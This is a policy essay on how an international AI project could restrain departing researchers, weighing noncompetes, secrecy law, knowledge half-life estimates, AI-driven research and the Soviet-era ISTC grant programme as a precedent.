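Published plans for a joint AI project focus far more on who should control it than on the people who would work there. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. They wanted it to be highly secure, but set aside the specific laws that members would need to enforce its monopoly. The monopoly would restrict researchers in much the same way as a noncompete. If every member state banned such development elsewhere, a researcher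 who left the consortium would have no competitor to join in those countries, though she could still go to a country that hadn't signed.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered a joint safety project modeled on CERN. They worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models. They also expected companies to hesitate to give outsiders access to the models, partly for security reasons. A secrecy rule like Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty might reassure the companies. But strict limits on later jobs might deter the companies' researchers from joining, because most would expect to return to the industry.

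William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that states could learn from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. They were mainly interested in how the United States shared control while keeping the largest say. Intelsat is also a useful precedent on employment, because it had few staff of its own in its early years. An American company, Comsat, managed the satellites, so most of the workers were under American employment law. An AI project could similarly hire an existing laboratory as its manager and avoid writing staff rules from scratch.

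In late 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, published a draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. It would require member countries to ban dangerous AI research by law. Such a ban applies to the work rather than to a person's employment history, so former project researchers would face the same restriction as everyone else in their country. It would be simpler to enforce than thousands of individual promises, but even researchers who had never learned any of the project's secrets could no longer do the banned work for a private employer.

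None of these plans seems to include staff regulations. They don't settle how much notice a researcher must give, whether the project may veto her next job, whether it would pay her in the meantime, or which state would prosecute her for a leak. A government deciding whether to lend its best researchers would want these answers before it signed, though it was reasonable for the plans to start with whether states would cooperate at all.

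### A researcher who leaves for a non-member state

Suppose Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands run an AI project in The Hague. A Canadian researcher who has led training runs there for three years resigns to join a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. She takes no files, and the United Arab Emirates isn't a member of the project.

Suppose a researcher at a project in the Netherlands is offered a job by a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. If the project is a treaty organisation with rules like the EU's, she has to report the offer, and the project will probably forbid her from accepting it for two years. She can challenge the decision before the tribunal that hears the project's staff disputes, and she might win if the project ignored a less severe option, such as letting her take the job on condition that she stayed off model training for the first year. She can also leave anyway. Under the European Court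 of Human Rights' decision on the Russian rocket engineer Bartik, the Netherlands can't lawfully stop her from leaving the country just because she knows secrets. The project can cancel any pay it has held back, but the laboratory can replace that money.

If the project is a Dutch company, a researcher's contract can include a noncompete. A Dutch judge may limit or cancel it if it harms her unfairly compared with the benefit to the company. A judge who upholds it can order her to pay a penalty for each day she works in Abu Dhabi. The company could collect that money from a house or savings in the Netherlands, so the penalty would have little force if she has few assets there.

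If a researcher is on loan from a Canadian national laboratory, Canadian law matters most. Canada can bind certain people to secrecy for life and imprison them for revealing "special operational information", which covers matters such as intelligence sources, codes and military plans. This would not obviously include a method for training a model, so Parliament would have to amend the law to cover one. Canada could also forbid its citizens to take certain jobs abroad, as the United States does with former intelligence officers. If the researcher were Indian, Canada would have no good legal basis for banning her from a job in Abu Dhabi.

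Criminal law is more likely to apply if the researcher discloses a secret than if she only changes jobs. If the Dutch government had classified the project's methods as state secrets, deliberately passing them on would be a crime under Dutch law, even for a foreigner in Abu Dhabi. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what she told her new colleagues, and they would need to take her into custody. Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law, and the Emirates would have no obvious reason to protect the secrets of a project that had excluded them. She could still be arrested if she visited a member state. If her parents live in Toronto, that risk might deter her more than the staff rules would.

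The members would have more success if they acted before she resigned. They could give each researcher access only to the parts of the work she needs, continue to vet staff after hiring them, and pay for a long notice period during which her knowledge goes out of date. They could also ask the Emirates to keep its laboratories from hiring the project's staff for two years. The Emirates might agree, but would probably want something in return, such as access to the project's models or a seat on its board.

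## Whether binding staff would keep knowledge from rival projects

If the members of an international AI project signed the right treaty and changed their own laws, they could delay some departing researchers. The delay would be worthwhile only if it kept something valuable from a rival. The argument for binding staff has five premises.

1. A few people hold knowledge that rival projects lack.
2. Some of them would leave to use it, out of ambition or the wish to be first.
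3. A legal delay lasts longer than the knowledge stays valuable.
4. The legal tool works in the place they go to.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost.

### What a rival could learn from one person

A rival may be behind because it has fewer chips, in which case hiring one of the project's researchers won't help it much. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much each model's score on a broad test depended on the computing power used to train it, on methods the whole field shared, and on its developer's own methods. Among the best models, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. The computing power used to train the top model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period.

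Developers' own methods mattered more below the frontier, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times more efficiently than others. A departing researcher could therefore help a rival most if it is short of chips. If she knows how to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a rival with 50,000 chips can train a model that would otherwise require 100,000.

The study probably understates what staff know. It attributes all the gains from a bigger training run to computing power, but somebody has to know how to keep a run of that size from failing. It also assigns each company a single level of efficiency for the whole period, although two models from one company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues think experimentation and new company methods may explain some of that variation, and people who took part in those experiments would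 remember them.

### When AI does much of the research

A departing researcher can't take the project's chips, and she can't lawfully take its models. If those chips and models now do much of the research, her memory may be worth less to a rival. For example, she might remember eighteen training methods that failed over a year of experiments. If the rival's AI agents can run the same tests in two weeks, she saves the rival only two weeks and the computing power that the failures would have used.

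Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also regularly tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

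Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

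*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from 1% in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any part of it.

The opposing view is that human judgement becomes scarcer as everything else becomes more plentiful, because the slower parts of a process limit its overall pace. Anthropic has found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues that faster coding adds little if other work is the bottleneck. Staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, according to a guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

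Anthropic wrote in June that people were still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. On this evidence, a rival that hires a researcher with good judgement gets someone who can direct a lot of AI labour.

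It is hard to tell how much AI adds to researchers' output. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey, from the company's February risk report, for its sample size and framing, among other things.

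Judgement may not stay scarce either. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose idea was better. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models could often correct a bad decision, but this doesn't mean they had better judgement overall.

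For now, AI probably reduces the number of people worth binding but makes losing each one more damaging. If models become better than people at choosing experiments, the project should worry much more about theft of the models and their records than about where its staff work next. Because a treaty can take years to negotiate, it should let the project relax its restrictions on staff without every member having to ratify an amendment.

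### Who would leave

Some researchers would surely leave, since Google DeepMind lost many of its best-known people in 2026 despite paying them well. But one of their reasons was frustration at being behind. People who want to be first have the strongest reason to leave when their project is behind, which is also when the leader has the least to learn from them. If their project is ahead, they know more that a rival wants, but they have a better reason to stay.

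Some people may still leave a leading project out of ambition. A researcher who isn't chosen to lead the next training run may prefer to run her own laboratory, and a project owned by governments can't offer her shares that might make her rich. Staff on loan may also go home because their own government wants them, as the British scientists at Los Alamos did. The premise therefore holds for a minority of staff, although the project can't easily tell in advance which ones.

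### How long a delay has to last

Suppose the value of what a researcher knows halves every *h* months after she leaves. If the law keeps her from working for a rival for *D* months, the share of the value left when she starts there is 2^(-*D*/*h*). With *h* = 6, a six-month delay leaves 50% and a year leaves 25%. The model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured *h* for AI methods.

| Value halves every | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
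|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |

In this model some value always remains, so the project has to decide how much it can tolerate. The value takes about 20 months to fall to a tenth if *h* is six, and about 40 if *h* is twelve. The twelve-month noncompete that an English court might enforce would be long enough for this only if knowledge lost half its value in less than four months.

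The best available clue to *h* is how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also found in May 2026 that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A one-year delay would leave about 13% of the value if *h* were four months, 30% if it were seven months and 55% if it were fourteen.

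These lags are a poor substitute for *h*, and they could mislead in either direction. A rival can match a model's performance without learning the method behind it, either by using more chips or by distillation (training its own model on the stronger model's outputs), and might still pay well for someone who knows the method. Or a rival might already know a particular method while trailing overall. The lags also come from a period when many researchers could change jobs freely, so binding them might make rivals slower to catch up.

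Progress in training efficiency gives another rough estimate of how long a secret stays useful to a rival. Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, which works out to a doubling about every seven months. Suppose a researcher knows a secret method that halves the computing power needed. If the field's progress replaces that method, the secret gives a rival no advantage after about seven months, or about fourteen if it cuts the computing power to a quarter. But if a rival can combine the secret with the field's other advances, the secret may keep nearly all its value.

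Court records, later papers and interviews could provide better evidence by showing when a laboratory first used a method and when each competitor began to use it. Economists could also ask researchers who waited zero, six or twelve months before joining a competitor how much of their knowledge was still new there. Companies would have to cooperate, and the comparison would be biased if the people with the most valuable knowledge also had the longest restrictions.

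The model also assumes that everything a researcher knows loses value over time, but her judgement about which experiments to trust may last for years. If 40% of her value to a rival is judgement that doesn't fade, and the rest halves every six months, she keeps 55% of her value after a year's delay instead of 25%. English courts would also treat much of that judgement as her own skill.

Delaying a researcher's move to a rival by a year is probably long enough for most specific training recipes to become outdated. The researcher's experience would still be useful after that, and a rare large discovery might stay valuable for longer than any court would restrain the person who knows it.

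### The places the law can't reach

A delay has no effect if the researcher moves somewhere that won't enforce it, such as California for a noncompete or Abu Dhabi for most of the legal tools a project might use. Suppose half of the people who leave go to such places. With *h* = 6, a one-year delay removes 75% of the value carried by the other half, or 37.5% of the total.

Binding staff may do even less to protect a secret that one person can explain to a rival. Suppose ten people know the secret and each has a 5% chance of leaving within a year for a rival beyond the law's reach. If their decisions are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will leave. Tacit knowledge leaks less easily, because a rival may need several members of a team to recreate what they did together.

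The gap is worst for the rivals that worry governments most, because a state that wants the knowledge for its own programme can shelter the person who brings it, as Pakistan did with A. Q. Khan. The members could better protect a valuable secret by limiting how many people know it than by binding all ten for another year.

### What binding staff would cost

The restrictions would first hurt the project's hiring, because some researchers would decline to join, as some freelance recruiters did when the noncompete was prominent. Leading AI researchers have more offers than those recruiters did, so more of them might turn down a strict project, and some would join its rivals instead.

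A hypothetical project has 200 researchers, ten of whom leave each year. If the restrictions are enforceable against half of those who leave, binding everyone delays five people a year. If the restrictions also deter one in ten of the project's preferred recruits, it has to fill 20 posts with its second choices or leave them empty. It would need to value the five delays very highly for the restrictions to be worthwhile. The comparison shows why a project shouldn't restrict staff who know little that a rival wants.

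Restrictions can also silence warnings about safety. A noncompete still lets a researcher speak, but it makes it much harder to resign in protest if she then can't work in her field for a year. Even an outside group that tests dangerous models might count as a competitor if it trains models of its own. A promise never to criticise the project, like the one DeepMind staff protested against, would silence her more directly. Silencing her would be especially harmful if the project had a monopoly on the most capable AI, because few people outside it could discover the same problem.

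Supporters of binding staff can reply that short, paid and narrow restraints avoid most of these drawbacks. The project could restrict only the people who know its most valuable methods, for six months on full pay. The restriction could cover only work on training highly capable models and explicitly allow safety testing, teaching and work for a regulator. The project could also leave staff free to criticise it. Six months' pay for ten people who earn $1 million a year would cost $5 million, which is very little compared with the price of the project's chips.

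A paid six-month restraint is a good reply to the objections about lost income and silence. Pay doesn't compensate an ambitious researcher for missing six months of a fast-moving field, though she would probably accept that more readily than missing a year or two. The project would also get less protection than from a longer restraint. When she starts her new job, half of the knowledge's value is left if its half-life *h* is six months, and 71% if it is twelve. The shorter restraint therefore makes sense mainly for recipes that go out of date quickly. A longer one might be justified for a handful of people who know an exceptional secret, if the project tells them about the restraint before they learn the secret and pays them for the whole period.

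### Paying people to stay

Governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Thousands of Soviet weapons scientists suddenly had little money and were free to travel. A mid-level Russian researcher earned about $100 a month in the 1990s, according to an estimate cited by the US National Academies. Western officials feared that Iran or North Korea would offer more.

In 1992 the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in March 1994. It funded civilian research by teams that included former weapons scientists. By the end of 2017, more than 76,000 scientists had received grants, and research grants totaled $569.4 million, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. That averages about $7,500 per person over more than two decades.

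In 1996 a National Academies committee judged the Center successful and modest in cost. But most grant recipients still worked at weapons institutes, and the grants didn't necessarily pay for all of their time. The committee noted a 1995 warning from Congress's auditors that some recipients might therefore still be doing weapons research.

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber studied whether such grants kept scientists from going to hostile countries. Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. The US State Department paid for their survey to evaluate the Center.

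Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, reported interviews with 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes, conducted between November 2002 and January 2003. They chose institutes where at least some staff had received money from the Center, and sampled extra recipients and unsuccessful applicants to compare them with other scientists. They drew names at random from the Center's lists and from personnel records, and paid each participant $10. Only 52 of the scientists they contacted refused.

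Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12% among grant recipients and 25% among the rest. Scientists who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than others.

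Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap is large, but the survey can't show that grants caused it. The Center chose whom to fund, and scientists who already had Western contacts may have been better at winning grants and less interested in North Korea. Interviewers also told respondents the survey would help evaluate Western programmes, so grant recipients had a reason to give reassuring answers. Grants from Russian sources didn't reduce willingness to go, according to the abstract of a 2005 conference paper also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. That could mean Western contacts mattered as well as money, or that the Russian grants were too small.

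The survey also missed some of the people who mattered most. Interviewers had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or somewhere distant. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the staff of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories.

Saying you would consider a job is also much less of a commitment than taking it. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. This could mean that the grants succeeded, or that most scientists would never have sold their secrets anyway.

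Paying people has a clear advantage over a noncompete because it can influence someone beyond the reach of any friendly court. The Center needed Russia's permission to operate there, but it didn't need a Russian judge to enforce a promise. Its grants also didn't stop anyone from criticising a government or a laboratory.

Paying the scientists was also cheap because they had few other ways to earn a living. An AI researcher deciding whether to leave an international project may have an offer worth millions of dollars. The project would be bidding against that offer, and Google's experience with Noam Shazeer suggests that a very large payment may buy only a couple of years. Money is also less effective at keeping people who want to be first than at keeping people who need an income.

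Payments also last only as long as governments want them to. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Center, even though the Center was supporting 342 projects there, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reports that Russian officials worried about espionage and thought the Center had finished its work. The Center closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan.

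An AI project could also pay departing researchers to use their skills on other work. Instead of sending a researcher home for six months, it could offer her a fellowship with a salary, computing power and freedom to publish work on safety or medicine. Her career would suffer less, and the public would get some benefit from the delay. She might accept the limits more willingly if she thought the knowledge was dangerous, since most of the Russian scientists in the survey favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. A fellowship probably wouldn't hold someone determined to build the most capable model first, but it could attract a researcher who mainly wants interesting work.
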